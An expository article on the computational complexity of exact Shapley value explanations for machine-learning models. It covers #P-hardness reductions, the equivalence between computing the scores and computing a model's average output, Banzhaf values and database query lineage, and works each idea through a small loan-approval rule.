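# The computational complexity of exact Shapley value explanations

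## What is a Shapley explanation, and what makes computing one hard?

A Shapley explanation gives each input feature of a predictive model a numerical score, and the scores together account for a single output of the model. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the scores show how far the applicant's income, debts and payment history each pushed the output up or down. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used the rule in 2017 to unify several existing explanation techniques, and their name for the result, SHAP, is still used.

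The rule treats features as players. To score a feature, one takes every possible set of the other features, compares the model's output when only that set is known with its output when the feature is known too, and averages the differences. With n features there are 2^(n−1) such sets, which is about four million for 23 features and more than 10^29 for 100, far too many to list. Whether the average can still be computed quickly depends on the model and on the assumptions made about the data.

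### The formula

Let F be the model, x the instance (the particular input whose output needs explaining) and n the number of features. A coalition is a set S of features held at their values in x. A value function v gives each coalition a number v(S), which stands for the model's output when one knows only the features in S. The Shapley value of feature i, which the literature also calls its SHAP value or SHAP score, is

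φ(i) = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave i out. The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The weights add up to 1, so the score is an average of marginal contributions.

The weights look arbitrary until one thinks of the features as arriving one at a time, in random order. Of the n! possible orders, exactly |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! have the members of S, and no other features, arriving before i. So the same score has a permutation form:

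φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

where the sum now runs over all n! orders and B is the set of features that arrive before i. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, define the score by the coalition form and switch to the permutation form when they turn to the limits of exact computation. The two are equal term by term once one groups the orders by B.

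We still have to choose v. A model normally needs a value for every feature to produce an output, so the features outside S must be given values in some way. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) describes three common choices. Let (x_S; z) be the input that agrees with x on S and with z elsewhere, and let E denote the average over a random input z from a distribution D.

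- Baseline value function: v(S) = F(x_S; r). The absent features take their values from one fixed reference input r.
- Interventional value function: v(S) = E[F(x_S; z)]. The absent features take random values from D, without regard to the known ones.
- Conditional value function: v(S) = E[F(z) | z_S = x_S]. The average covers only those random inputs that agree with x on S.

If the features are independent under D (that is, D is a product distribution), the interventional and conditional value functions are equal, because knowing some features gives no information about the others. Otherwise, the two functions generally differ, and one can be harder to compute than the other.

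### A worked example

For example, the model F = x1 AND (x2 OR x3) could represent a rule that approves a loan (output 1) when the applicant has a steady income (x1) and either collateral (x2) or a guarantor (x3). Each feature is 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The instance to explain is (1,1,1), an applicant who has all three. With three features, there are eight coalitions.

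| Coalition S | v(S) | Why |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 3/8 | three of the eight inputs give output 1 |
| {x1} | 3/4 | x2 OR x3 holds with probability 3/4 |
| {x2} | 1/2 | the output now equals x1 |
| {x3} | 1/2 | the output now equals x1 |
| {x1, x2} | 1 | x3 no longer matters |
| {x1, x3} | 1 | x2 no longer matters |
| {x2, x3} | 1/2 | the output equals x1 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 1 | the model's actual output |

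For n = 3 the weight w(S) is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for a single feature and 1/3 for a pair. Taking S in the order empty, one feature, the other feature, both:

φ(x1) = 1/3 · (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 · (1 − 1/2) + 1/6 · (1 − 1/2) + 1/3 · (1 − 1/2) = 11/24

φ(x2) = 1/3 · (1/2 − 3/8) + 1/6 · (1 − 3/4) + 1/6 · (1/2 − 1/2) + 1/3 · (1 − 1) = 1/12

Since x2 and x3 play the same role in the model, φ(x3) = 1/12 too. The permutation form gives the same answer more briefly. x1 adds 3/8 in the two of six orders where it comes first and 1/2 in the other four, so its average is 11/24. Income therefore gets five and a half times as much credit as collateral, which seems reasonable because the rule requires income.

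The scores depend on the value function as well as the model. With the baseline value function and the reference input (0,0,0), the same model and instance give 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Dependence between features also matters. Suppose that the applicants with collateral were exactly those with a steady income, so that x1 always equalled x2. Under the conditional value function, knowing that x2 = 1 would imply that x1 = 1, so v({x2}) would be 1. Under the interventional value function, x1 would still be drawn independently of x2 and equal 1 with probability 1/2, so v({x2}) would stay at 1/2.

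### Efficiency and linearity

The complexity proofs rely heavily on two properties of the scores. One is efficiency: the scores of all the features add up to v(all) − v(empty). For the interventional and conditional value functions, this is F(x) − E[F], the prediction minus the average output. For the baseline value function, it is F(x) − F(r). In the example, the scores 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12 add up to 5/8, which is 1 − 3/8. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, explain efficiency by supposing that the features of the instance are revealed one by one, in any order. The expected output starts at E[F] and ends at F(x), and each feature contributes the change that occurs when it is revealed. These changes add up to F(x) − E[F] in every order, so their averages over all orders, which are the scores, do too.

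The other property is linearity in the model. If G is a weighted sum of models, G = λ1·F1 + λ2·F2 + …, then each feature's score for G is the same weighted sum of its scores for F1, F2 and so on. This holds because v is an average of outputs (or, for the baseline, a single output), and the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v.

Linearity gives a second way to compute the scores in the example, without listing coalitions. On inputs of 0 and 1, the model equals the polynomial x1·x2 + x1·x3 − x1·x2·x3. The product x1·x2 has output 1 on the instance and average output 1/4, so by efficiency its two features share 3/4. They are interchangeable, so each gets 3/8. Likewise, the product x1·x3 gives 3/8 each to x1 and x3. The triple product has 7/8 to share among three features, so each gets 7/24. Combining these shares as in the polynomial, x1 gets 3/8 + 3/8 − 7/24 = 11/24, and x2 gets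 3/8 − 7/24 = 1/12. However, the polynomial for a larger formula may have exponentially many terms.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists study how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input, measured as the number of symbols needed to write the input down. For a Shapley explanation, the input consists of the model, the distribution (or the reference input) and the instance. Each number in the input adds to the size according to how many binary digits it has, so a weight of one million adds about 20 bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on every input is bounded by some fixed polynomial in the input size. A problem is considered tractable if it has such an algorithm.

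The complexity of computing Shapley values depends on how the game is described. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) point out that if the input is a table of all 2^n coalition values, plugging the table into the formula takes time polynomial in the size of the table. This algorithm is technically efficient but useless, because the table is itself exponential in n. Asking how hard the Shapley value is to compute is therefore meaningful only when the description is compact, as a formula, a decision tree or a neural network usually is.

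The relevant notion of hardness comes from counting problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. The standard example is deciding whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment, where the assignment itself is the certificate. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of corresponding counting problems, in which the task is to count the certificates. Its best-known member is #SAT, the problem of counting a formula's satisfying assignments.

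A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm for A that may call a solver for B as a subroutine, at a cost of one step per call. The textbook chapter *#P-completeness* defines a function as #P-hard if every function in #P reduces to it, and as #P-complete if it also lies in #P. Since #SAT is #P-complete, a proof that Shapley values are #P-hard needs only one ingredient, a way to count satisfying assignments with the help of a Shapley solver. It is easy to get the direction wrong. Computing Shapley values by means of a counting solver shows that they are no harder than counting, which is a positive result. (Shapley values can also be fractions or negative numbers, while functions in #P take whole-number values, so the usual claim is #P-hardness and not #P-completeness.)

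A #P-hardness proof rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if some problem in #P has none. This assumption is weaker than P ≠ NP, because an algorithm that counts satisfying assignments also determines whether any exist. Counting seems to be much harder than deciding. For example, a monotone 2CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of two variables without negations. Setting every variable to 1 satisfies it, so the decision problem is trivial, but counting its satisfying assignments is #P-complete. A further reason is Toda's 1989 theorem, presented in Arora and Barak's *Computational Complexity* (2007), that a polynomial-time algorithm for #SAT would yield one for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that starts with P and NP.

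A hardness result of this kind describes the worst case in a class of models. Under the assumption above, no single algorithm computes the scores in polynomial time for every model in the class. A small model can still be easy. The loan rule in the example is a monotone 2CNF formula (write x1 as x1 OR x1), a class with #P-hard scores, yet a reader can work out its scores by hand in a few minutes. Hardness also doesn't rule out fast computation for large models with helpful structure, or algorithms that happen to be fast on the inputs people care about. Hardness carries over from a class to any larger class that contains it, since the difficult models are still there, and tractability carries over from a class to any smaller class it contains. These results cover only exact values; approximating them to within a fixed distance or factor is a separate problem.

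### Many terms do not prove hardness

It is tempting to argue that the Shapley formula has exponentially many terms and must therefore take exponential time. The linear model is the simplest counterexample. Let F(x) = w0 + w1·x1 + … + wn·xn, and use the interventional value function. Adding feature i to a coalition replaces the average of feature i by its actual value and leaves everything else alone, so the marginal contribution is wi · (xi − E[xi]) for every S. An average of 2^(n−1) equal numbers is that number:

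φ(i) = wi · (xi − E[xi])

For F = 2 + 3·x1 − x2 + 5·x3, with fair coin tosses as features and the instance (1,1,1), the scores are 3/2, −1/2 and 5/2. They sum to 7/2, which is the prediction 9 minus the average 11/2. Each score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so 30 features take only 30 subtractions and 30 multiplications, even though they form more than a billion coalitions. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, describe this case as well known and credit a closed formula to Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko. The shortcut fails under the conditional value function when features are dependent, because knowing feature i can shift the averages of the other features, and their terms then no longer cancel.

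A feature's marginal contribution never varies in the linear model, but it does in the loan example, where x2 adds 1/8, 1/4 or nothing depending on which features are already present. This variation alone does not make Shapley values hard to compute. Deng and Papadimitriou study a game whose players are the nodes of a graph with a weight on each edge, and a coalition earns the total weight of the edges inside it. Their example is cities dividing the income from a highway network. What a city adds depends entirely on which neighbours are already there, yet its Shapley value is just half the total weight of its own edges. By linearity, each edge can be treated as a separate game. The edge's weight is added when the later of its two endpoints arrives, and each endpoint is the later one in half of all orders.

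The number of terms in a sum is a poor guide to how hard the sum is to compute, and not only for Shapley values. The determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix are both sums of n! products of entries, one for each permutation, and differ only in that half the terms of the determinant carry a minus sign. Standard algorithms compute the determinant in polynomial time, but *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant, 1979) proved that computing the permanent is #P-complete even when every entry is 0 or 1. Showing that a sum is hard to compute therefore requires a reduction.

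### From cooperative games to classifiers

Such reductions for the Shapley value predate its use in machine learning. Arenas and colleagues cite results going back to 1992, when Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern published a hardness proof for cooperative games. Two years later, Deng and Papadimitriou compared their graph game, where the Shapley value is easy to compute, with the weighted majority game, where it is hard. Each player in the weighted majority game has a whole-number weight, and a coalition earns 1 if it holds more than half the total weight and 0 otherwise.

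Their proof starts from a counting version of the knapsack problem, which is to count the subsets of the whole numbers a1, …, am that add up to exactly M/2, where M is the total of all the numbers. This is #P-complete even if all the solutions have the same number of elements, k. The proof makes each number the weight of a player and adds one more player of weight 1. The extra player turns a losing coalition into a winning one exactly when the others in it weigh M/2. Its Shapley value is therefore the number of solutions times the fixed factor k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)!, and dividing by that factor recovers the count. With the numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, for example, the target is 3, and the four solutions each pair a 1 with a 2. The factor is 2! · 2!/5! = 1/30, so the extra player's Shapley value is 4/30 = 2/15, and dividing this by 1/30 gives the count of 4.

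Deng and Papadimitriou were careful to add that all such results depend on how one represents the game. A classifier together with a distribution is one more representation, and for that case Bertossi and colleagues gave an early hardness proof in March 2020. They took monotone 2CNF formulas as classifiers, with every feature an independent fair coin toss, and explained the instance in which all features are 1. The formula outputs 1 there, so efficiency gives

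E[F] = 1 − (sum of all the scores)

and multiplying by 2^n turns the average output into the number of satisfying assignments. One call to the solver per feature is enough. (At one point the paper words the reduction the other way round, but the steps run in the direction that hardness requires.) On the loan rule the recipe gives 1 − 5/8 = 3/8, and 8 · 3/8 = 3, the three inputs that lead to approval. The proof needs nothing about the classifier beyond its output on one instance and the difficulty of its average, so it works just as well for other classes of models whose average output is hard to compute.

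Bertossi and colleagues responded by switching to the empirical distribution, which gives each row of a dataset equal probability. When computing scores, they stopped enlarging a coalition once all the rows matching it had the same outcome. This method was still exponential in the worst case, but they report that it worked with up to 30 features.

The systematic study began later that year with two independent preprints. In July, *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a broad family of Boolean circuits that includes binary decision trees. It also showed that, under a mild condition on the class of models, computing the scores is at least as hard as model counting (counting the inputs on which the model outputs 1). In September, Van den Broeck and colleagues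 proved that for any model under a product distribution, the scores are exactly as hard to compute as the model's average output, up to polynomial factors. Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that this result covers their circuits, though their own algorithm is more direct.

Both groups were responding in part to a 2020 paper by Lundberg and co-workers, which claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for decision trees. Arenas and colleagues found its proof not detailed enough to follow and gave their own for Boolean trees with independent features. Van den Broeck and colleagues argued that the algorithm was incorrect as stated and could not be fixed, because the problem it was meant to solve is #P-hard. These findings are compatible because the algorithm was meant for the conditional value function under a distribution with dependent features, where even a model that returns a single feature unchanged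 can have scores that are hard to compute.

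## Why is an exact explanation as hard to compute as the model's average output?

Bertossi and colleagues needed only one step to get from Shapley values to a model's average output. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, when the features are independent, there is also a way back. Their theorem covers every model F whose features take finitely many values and whose output on a single input one can compute in polynomial time. For any such F, the following two problems reduce to each other in polynomial time:

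- given a product distribution and an instance, compute the Shapley values of all n features;
- given a product distribution, compute the average output E[F].

The reduction in the other direction is more surprising, because a Shapley value combines 2^n coalition values, each an average over many inputs, yet it can be computed from only a polynomial number of plain averages of F. The many known results about computing averages therefore carry over to Shapley values. Averages are easy to compute for decision trees, so Shapley values are too, while both are hard to compute for logistic regression.

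The theorem also holds for each model separately, because the reductions call the solver only on F itself, with different probabilities for its features.

### From scores to the average

The easy direction is the efficiency argument of Bertossi and colleagues: E[F] equals F(x) minus the sum of the n scores. For a Boolean classifier with fair coin tosses as features, it gives the identity that Arenas and colleagues use for their hardness results:

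number of satisfying inputs = 2^n · (F(x) − sum of the scores)

Any instance x works, not only the input with every feature equal to 1. For the loan rule x1 AND (x2 OR x3), we can use the applicant (0,0,0). The scores are then −5/24 for x1 and −1/12 each for x2 and x3, which add up to −3/8. The output on this instance is 0, so the count is 8 · (0 + 3/8) = 3, as before. Because any x works, we don't need to find a satisfying input first, which can itself be a hard problem.

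### From the average to the scores

For the other direction, suppose first that every feature is 0 or 1. We can also assume that the instance is (1,1,…,1), because we can swap the names of the two values for any feature that is 0 in the instance. Let p_j be the probability that feature j equals 1, and let i be the feature to score.

The weight w(S) in the Shapley formula depends only on the size of S, so one can group the coalitions by size:

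φ(i) = Σ w_k · D_k, with w_k = k! (n − 1 − k)! / n!

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and D_k is the sum of the marginal contributions of i to all coalitions of size k. There are only n of these sums, although the middle ones have exponentially many terms.

The next step takes feature i out of the model. Let F1 be F with feature i set to 1, and F0 be F with feature i set to 0. Both are functions of the other n − 1 features. For a function G of those features, write E[G | S] for its average when the features in S equal 1. Adding i to the coalition S gives the value E[F1 | S]. Without i, the feature is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, so the value is p_i · E[F1 | S] + (1 − p_i) · E[F0 | S]. Subtracting, the marginal contribution of i to S is

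(1 − p_i) · (E[F1 | S] − E[F0 | S])

It is therefore enough to find, for G = F1 and for G = F0, the sums

v_k = sum of E[G | S] over all S of size k

The trick is to get all the v_k at once by shifting the probabilities. Let m be the number of features of G (here n − 1), pick a number z ≥ 0, and replace each p_j by

p_j' = (p_j + z) / (1 + z)

One way to draw a feature with this new probability is to toss a biased coin first. With probability z/(1 + z) the coin comes up heads and the feature is simply set to 1. Otherwise the feature takes a random value with its old probability p_j. The features whose coins came up heads form a random coalition, and a particular coalition S turns up with probability z^|S| / (1 + z)^m. Given S, the average of G is E[G | S]. If E_z[G] denotes the average of G under the shifted probabilities, then E_z[G] is the sum of E[G | S] · z^|S| / (1 + z)^m over all S.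 Multiplying by (1 + z)^m and collecting coalitions of equal size gives

v_0 + v_1·z + v_2·z² + … + v_m·z^m = (1 + z)^m · E_z[G]

Van den Broeck and colleagues derive this identity by swapping the order of the sums over coalitions and inputs. Each input's probability is then multiplied by 1 + z/p_j for every feature j that equals 1 in that input.

The left side is a polynomial in z whose m + 1 coefficients are the unknown sums, and one call to the solver gives its value at any chosen z. Calling the solver at m + 1 different values of z therefore gives m + 1 linear equations in the unknown sums. The row of the system for a given z is (1, z, z², …, z^m), so the matrix is a Vandermonde matrix. Its determinant is the product of the differences between the chosen values of z, which is nonzero because the values are different, so the solution is unique. With z = 0, 1, …, m, the numbers stay short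 enough for the whole calculation to take polynomial time.

A solver for F also works for F1 and F0, because we can set the probability of feature i to 1 or 0. This completes the proof for binary features.

### The loan example again

For x1 in the loan rule, F1 is x2 OR x3. F0 is always 0, so it drops out. This leaves G = x2 OR x3, with m = 2, so three calls to the solver are enough.

| z | Shifted probability of x2 and x3 | E_z[G] | (1 + z)² · E_z[G] |
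|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 15/4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 35/36 | 35/4 |

The equations are v_0 = 3/4, v_0 + v_1 + v_2 = 15/4 and v_0 + 2v_1 + 4v_2 = 35/4. Their solution is v_0 = 3/4, v_1 = 2 and v_2 = 1, so the polynomial is 3/4 + 2z + z². The coefficients agree with a direct calculation: G averages 3/4 when nothing is known, it is certain to be 1 once either x2 or x3 is known, and there is one coalition that contains both. With the weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and the factor 1 − p_1 = 1/2,

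φ(x1) = 1/2 · (1/3 · 3/4 + 1/6 · 2 + 1/3 · 1) = 11/24

which is the score found earlier from the table of coalitions.

For x2, F1 is x1, with polynomial 1/2 + (3/2)z + z², and F0 is x1 AND x3, with polynomial 1/4 + z + z². Subtracting the second polynomial from the first gives 1/4 + z/2, so φ(x2) = 1/2 · (1/3 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/2) = 1/12.

The solver had to use probabilities of 3/4 and 5/6, even though the question was about fair coin tosses. The reduction therefore needs weighted model counting, in which each variable has its own probability, and an algorithm that only counts satisfying inputs is not enough. The easy direction doesn't need this because it uses a single distribution throughout.

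### Features with more than two values

Real features often have more than two values, such as an applicant's occupation. A Shapley value, however, depends only on whether each feature takes its value in the instance or some other value. Van den Broeck and colleagues therefore replace F by a function of n yes-or-no features. Its output on a given pattern of yeses and noes is the average of F over all inputs that match the instance exactly where the pattern has a yes. The scores stay the same, and a solver for averages of F can average the new function too. To make feature j match the instance with probability q, one gives the instance's value probability q and scales the probabilities of the other values so that they share 1 − q in their old proportions. (The formula in the paper has one normalising constant for all the features together. The probabilities add up to 1 only if each feature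 has its own.)

Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) give a shorter argument in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, a later generalisation of the theorem. They note that the coin toss works for any finite set of values. On heads the feature takes its value in the instance, and on tails it takes a random value from its old distribution. Suppose a feature has three values with probabilities 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5, and the instance has the first. With z = 1 the coin is fair, and the probabilities become 3/4, 3/20 and 1/10. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

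*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, a 2026 paper that applies the theorem to ranking rules, points out that the conditional definition fails for continuous features because it conditions on an event of probability zero.

### What the reduction costs

Each score requires 2n averages, n for F1 and n for F0, plus the time to solve the linear equations, which is O(n³) according to Van den Broeck and colleagues. A model with 30 features requires 60 averages per score and 1,800 for all 30 scores. Going through the coalitions one by one would require more than a billion averages. If computing an average takes time linear in the size of the model, as it does for some Boolean circuits, computing the scores takes that time multiplied by a polynomial in n.

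One can do better by looking at the arrival of features in continuous time. Suppose each feature arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so this is the permutation form of the Shapley value in another guise. When feature i arrives at time t, each other feature is already there with probability t, independently of the rest. Let g(t) be the expected marginal contribution of i at that moment. Then

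φ(i) = ∫ g(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

This formula comes from the game theorist Guillermo Owen. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives g(t) as the slope, along a diagonal, of a function that extends the game from coalitions to probabilities. Setting t = z/(1 + z), the chance of heads, connects the formula to the interpolation proof. For x1 in the loan rule, x2 and x3 are each 1 with probability (1 + t)/2, so g(t) = 1/2 · (1 − (1 − t)²/4), and the integral is 1/2 · (1 − 1/12) = 11/24.

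Since g is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, its values at n points determine it. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) computes scores by recovering g from such values, again with a Vandermonde system. But the score requires only the integral of g, not its coefficients. Gauss–Legendre quadrature replaces an integral with a weighted sum of values at specific points. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes, the result is exact for a polynomial once the number of points exceeds half its degree. For 30 features, 15 points are enough, which reduces the number of averages per score from 60 to 30. The points are generally irrational, so a computer has to round them. The rounding makes little difference in practice, but a proof about exact computation is easier with interpolation at whole numbers.

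### Where the proof needs independence

The easy reduction, from average output to Shapley scores, doesn't require independent features, because efficiency holds for every distribution. So if a model's average output is hard to compute under some class of distributions, its Shapley scores are also hard to compute.

The other direction uses independence in two places. The first is the removal of feature i, where the proof assumes that learning the value of feature i does not change the probabilities of the other features, and that learning the values of the features in S does not change p_i. Without independence, E[F1 | S] and E[F0 | S] would have to be averages over different distributions, and p_i would vary with S.

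The coin tosses also require independence, because fixing the features in a coalition S must leave the probabilities of the other features unchanged, for every S. Otherwise, the exponentially many cases would not merge into one distribution with independent features, the only kind the solver accepts. If x1 always equalled x2, for instance, then under the conditional value function, fixing x2 at 1 would also fix x1 at 1, and adjusting the two probabilities separately could not reproduce that.

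Van den Broeck and colleagues found distributions with dependent features under which the model's average output is easy to compute but Shapley scores are #P-hard. Unless every problem in #P has a polynomial-time algorithm, no proof can show that scores are as easy to compute as averages for every distribution.

### Other ways of weighting coalitions

The argument uses the Shapley weights w_k only at the end, after the linear system has given the sums D_k. Any other weights that depend only on the size of the coalition would also have worked. Barceló and colleagues observe this and then ask when the easy direction also holds for such weights.

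Let q_k ≥ 0 be the weight that an index gives to each coalition of size k, with the weights over all coalitions adding up to 1. The best-known alternative to the Shapley value is the Banzhaf value, which weights all 2^(n−1) coalitions equally, so q_k = 1/2^(n−1) for every k. In the loan example, x1 contributes 3/8 to the empty coalition and 1/2 to each of the other three, so its Banzhaf value is 15/32. The other two features get 3/32 each, which brings the total to 21/32, whereas F(x) − E[F] is 20/32. Banzhaf values are therefore not efficient, and subtracting their sum from F(x) does not generally give E[F].

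If q_0 > 0, so that the empty coalition has positive weight, Barceló and colleagues can still recover the average by interpolating a second time. Let c_k be the sum of v(S) over all coalitions of size k, now including those that contain i. Then c_0 is the average, E[F], and c_n is F(x), which is known. For each z, they use the solver to compute the indices of all n features under the shifted probabilities, then add them up. The total is a linear combination of c_0, …, c_n with known coefficients, so n different values of z give n linear equations for the n unknowns c_0, …, c_(n−1). Because q_0 > 0, the coefficient of c_k is a polynomial in z of degree exactly k, so the equations have a unique solution.

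On the loan rule, the Banzhaf values add up to 21/32 for z = 0, 77/256 for z = 1 and 165/864 for z = 2. After some rearranging, the three equations are

3c_0 + c_1 − c_2 = 3/8

3c_0 + 5c_1 + 3c_2 = 139/8

3c_0 + 9c_1 + 15c_2 = 435/8

and they give c_2 = 5/2, c_1 = 7/4 and c_0 = 3/8, which is the average output of the rule.

The condition on q_0 is there because E[F] is the value of only the empty coalition, whose coefficient in each equation is −n·q_0. When q_0 = 0, E[F] drops out of every equation.

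Barceló and colleagues show that some condition is necessary by putting all the weight on the largest coalition, the one with every feature except i. The resulting index, which they call the marginal value, compares F(x) with the average output when only feature i is unknown. With binary features this takes two evaluations of F, so the index is easy to compute for every model in the theorem's scope, including formulas whose satisfying inputs are #P-hard to count. A reduction from averages to this index would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for counting them. The index also discards information that the average depends on. For the loan rule on the instance (1,1,1), the marginal values are 1 − p_1 for x1 and 0 for the other two features, because the output stays 1 when only the collateral or only the guarantor is missing. The model that returns x1 has the same marginal values on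 this instance for every choice of probabilities, but when the features are fair coin tosses, its average is 1/2 and the loan rule's is 3/8.

Barceló and colleagues give a sufficient condition for an index to be as hard to compute as the model's average output, but they leave open whether some indices with q_0 = 0 are also that hard.

#### Why Banzhaf values need only two averages

The Banzhaf value gives all coalitions equal weight, which amounts to tossing a fair coin for each other feature to decide whether it joins. This is the coin toss from the proof with z = 1, so one shift of the probabilities gives the whole average over coalitions, without a linear system. The Banzhaf value of feature i is then the average of F with feature i at its value in the instance, minus the average with feature i drawn from its own distribution. For x1 in the loan rule, x2 and x3 each have a shifted probability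 of 3/4, so the value is 15/16 − 15/32 = 15/32.

Barceló and colleagues prove the same for any index in which features join independently, even with a different probability for each. In the Shapley value, features do not join independently, because they share a random arrival time. If one feature has already arrived, the time is probably late, so others are more likely to have arrived too. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) obtains Shapley values by computing Banzhaf-style values for several joining probabilities and integrating over those probabilities.

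The method also extends from single features to groups. An interaction index for x2 and x3 averages v(S ∪ {x2, x3}) − v(S ∪ {x2}) − v(S ∪ {x3}) + v(S) over the coalitions S that contain neither feature. In the loan rule, this expression equals −1/8 when S is empty and −1/4 when S = {x1}. Both values are negative because collateral and a guarantor can replace each other. For a group of m features, if the index's weights depend only on the sizes of the group and the coalition, Barceló and colleagues compute the index from (n − m + 1)(m + 1) averages, which they combine by interpolating a polynomial in two variables. If the features outside the group join the coalition independently, 2^m averages are enough, however many features the model has.

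### Boolean functions without probabilities

All these proofs rely on changing the probabilities. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (Kara, Olteanu and Suciu, 2023) studies a setting without probabilities. The players are the variables of a Boolean function F, and the value of a coalition S is the output of F when the variables in S are 1 and the rest are 0. This is the baseline value function with the instance (1,…,1) and the reference input (0,…,0).

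By efficiency, the Shapley values add up to F(1,…,1) − F(0,…,0). This sum takes only two evaluations of F to compute and doesn't reveal how many inputs satisfy F, so adding up the Shapley values no longer gives that count. Kara and colleagues nevertheless proved that computing Shapley values is equivalent to model counting (counting the satisfying inputs) for any class of functions closed under OR-substitution. A class is closed in this sense if replacing variables of any function in it with ORs of new variables gives a function that is also in the class, or that can be rewritten in polynomial time as one that is.

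These substitutions do the work that the probabilities did before. An OR of ℓ new variables is true for 2^ℓ − 1 of their 2^ℓ settings and false for only one. Let N_k be the number of satisfying inputs of F with exactly k ones. Replacing every variable by an OR of ℓ new ones gives a function with

N_0 + N_1·(2^ℓ − 1) + N_2·(2^ℓ − 1)² + … + N_n·(2^ℓ − 1)^n

satisfying inputs. This is the same kind of polynomial as before, with 2^ℓ − 1 in the place of z. The loan rule has two satisfying inputs with two ones and one with three, so for ℓ = 2 the formula gives 2 · 9 + 27 = 45 out of 64. Counting for n + 1 values of ℓ and solving a Vandermonde system yields all the N_k, and the Shapley values follow from the size-by-size counts of F and of F with one variable set to 0.

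In the other direction, Kara and colleagues keep the variable x_i, replace every other variable with an OR of ℓ new ones, and ask for the Shapley value of x_i. The equation for this step in the 2023 version of the paper is wrong because it applies the formula for the total count to inputs with a fixed number of ones. For example, replacing x2 in x1 AND x2 with an OR of two variables gives the loan rule. The printed equation gives x1 a Shapley value of 3/2, but the correct value under this value function is 2/3.

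The argument can be repaired with random arrival times. At time t, none of the ℓ variables in an OR has arrived with probability (1 − t)^ℓ. Let d_k be the number of coalitions of k other variables in the original F for which F outputs 1 with x_i = 1, minus the number for which it outputs 1 with x_i = 0. The Shapley value of x_i is then the sum over k of

d_k · ∫ (1 − (1 − t)^ℓ)^k · (1 − t)^(ℓ(n−1−k)) dt

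Taking ℓ = 1, …, n gives n linear equations for the n unknowns d_k. Their matrix is invertible because it reduces to a matrix with entries 1/(ℓj + 1) for j = 0, …, n − 1, which is a form of Cauchy matrix.

The last step in the paper is sound because adding up d_k over all the variables gives (k + 1)·N_(k+1) − (n − k)·N_k, so the remaining counts can be computed one after another from N_0 = F(0,…,0). For the loan rule, the totals for k = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 4 and 1. These give N_1 = 0, N_2 = 2 and N_3 = 1, so three inputs satisfy the rule.

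The closure condition is less restrictive than it looks. Kara and colleagues show that the Boolean circuits studied by Arenas and colleagues, whose averages are easy to compute, satisfy it once each OR is slightly rewritten. They also allow variables to be replaced by ANDs instead of ORs. This helps with monotone 2CNF formulas, because an OR-substitution makes the clauses too long, while an AND-substitution only splits each clause into several short ones.

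If the variables have probabilities, the closure condition is unnecessary. In *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions*, Karmakar, Monet and colleagues (2024) let each variable take part in the game with its own probability. They then average its Shapley value over the possible games, counting it as 0 in games where the variable is absent. Their example is (A AND a) OR (C AND c), where A, a, C and c have probabilities 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If all four variables take part, each has a Shapley value of 0.25. The expected values are 0.076 each for A and a and 0.216 each for C and c, and they add up to 0.584, the probability that the formula is true. Computing expected Shapley values is equivalent to computing this probability for every class of functions that can be evaluated in polynomial time when all variables are 0. For expected Banzhaf values, which lack efficiency, Karmakar and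 colleagues proved the equivalence only under closure conditions.

### Explaining the answers to database queries

The interest in Boolean functions comes largely from databases, where the Shapley value measures how much each row contributes to a query's answer. The lineage of a yes-or-no query is a Boolean formula, with one variable per row, that is true exactly when the rows present make the answer yes. Suppose one table lists students, another lists courses, and a third records who takes which course. The query asks whether any listed student takes any listed course. If the enrolment records are fixed and the players are the student and course rows, the lineage is an OR of pairs "this student AND this course", one for each enrolment.

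Every formula of this form arises from some choice of enrolments, and counting the satisfying inputs of such formulas is #P-hard. By the equivalence, so is computing the Shapley values. An OR-substitution changes the lineage, however, and may therefore require a different query. Kara and colleagues handle this by adding a column to each table whose rows are players, so that a row can have several copies, any one of which is enough. The method gave them a new proof that, for queries that join tables and use each table at most once, Shapley values are easy to compute if the query is hierarchical and #P-hard otherwise. A query is hierarchical if, for any two of its variables, the sets of tables in which they occur are either disjoint or nested. The student query is not hierarchical, because the student variable occurs in the student and enrolment tables and the course variable in the course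 and enrolment tables.

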